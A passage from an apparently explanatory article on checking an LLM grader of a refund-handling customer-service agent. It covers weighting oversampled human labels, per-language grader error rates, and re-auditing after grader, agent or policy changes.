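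The company can look for extra failures without relying on the grader. It can search for promised refunds with no matching payment, customers who came back about the same order, and complaints that reached a manager. It can also simulate refunds in which the payment always fails. These extra cases may be easier or harder to judge than ordinary failures, so the company should also report the grader's results on them separately.

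Reviewers will find bad conversations most easily among those the grader failed, but oversampling that group makes the false-pass rate, the share of bad conversations that the grader passed, look too low. In the audit, the outside grader failed 20,000 conversations, of which 16,000 were bad, and passed 80,000, of which 4,000 were bad. It therefore passed 4,000 of the 20,000 bad conversations, a false-pass rate of 20%. If reviewers label 100 conversations from each group, they will find about 80 bad ones in the first and 5 in the second. The grader passed 5 of these 85, which suggests a false-pass rate of only 6%.

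The true figure is 20%. To recover it, the company has to weight the labels by the size of each pile. Each labelled conversation from the first pile counts as 200 conversations, and each one from the second counts as 800. This gives 16,000 bad conversations that the grader failed and 4,000 that it passed, so the grader passed 20% of the 20,000 bad conversations.

Extra bad cases improve the overall rate less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, which works best for accurate graders:

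bad / good ≈ (1 / reported − 1) × √[false-pass / (1 − true-pass)]

For the outside grader, this ratio is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or about 67 bad and 133 good conversations. That split shrinks the rate correction's margin only from 4.9 to 4.7 points. For the self-grader, a split near the best one shrinks the margin from 11.6 to 10.8 points.

The main reason to collect more bad conversations is to notice when the grader changes. If the measured false-pass rate rises from 40% in one audit to 60% in the next, 40 bad conversations per audit would give a margin of error of about 21 points on the 20-point difference, so the company couldn't be confident that the true rate had risen. With 100 per audit, the margin would be 14 points, and the rise would be clear.

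PPI needs either the random sample or a properly weighted one. Including the extra failures without weighting them would make the agent look much worse than it is.

### Results by topic and language

A grader's overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate for one group of customers. Suppose 80,000 of the audited conversations are in English and 20,000 are in Spanish, and the agent resolves 80% of each. The outside grader passes 10% of the bad English conversations and 60% of the bad Spanish ones, so it still passes 20% of all bad conversations.

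| | True rate | Reported | Corrected with overall error rates | Corrected with the language's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 78% | 77% | 80% |
| Spanish | 80% | 88% | 91% | 80% |

If it used the overall rates, the company would conclude that its Spanish service was 13 points better than its English one, and might take reviewers off the Spanish conversations, where the grader is missing most of the failures. The same can happen with topics, since a grader may judge delivery questions well and refund exceptions badly.

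*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven grading can bias a score and includes a version of its method that lets a grader's error rates differ between groups. Labelling enough conversations in each group is harder than the statistics. A random sample of 200 would contain about 40 Spanish conversations, only eight of them bad, far too few to estimate a false-pass rate. The company needs a separate sample for each language or topic it wants to act on. Where it can't collect one, it should publish the human result with its wide margin of error and leave the group out of any ranking.

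### After a change

How much of this the company has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The grader's model or instructions | Run the new grader on the conversations people have already labelled |
| The agent's model, instructions or tools | Draw a new random sample from the live agent and label it |
| The refund policy | Update the grader's rubric, then label new conversations under the new policy |
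| The mix of customers or topics | Label a new sample, or recalculate from each topic's own error rates if those still hold |

Changing the grader is the easiest case because the old human labels remain valid. The company still has to regrade the labeled conversations with the new grader, because converting its scores with anchor conversations doesn't show which failures the new grader misses.

When the agent changes, the company has to pay for new labels. It can collect them before the full launch by sending a small share of live conversations to the new version and labelling a sample. To compare the two versions, the company needs labels for each.

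A policy change is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If the refund limit moves from thirty days to sixty, an old label that marks a refusal on day forty as correct is now wrong, and a grader that still applies the old limit will match it. The company can keep the old conversations, but someone has to relabel the affected ones.

Some changes happen without notice, such as when a developer updates the model behind the grader. The company can detect them without new human work by regrading the same stored conversations every month. A few verdicts may change by chance, so the company should first run the grader twice on the same day to see how many normally change.
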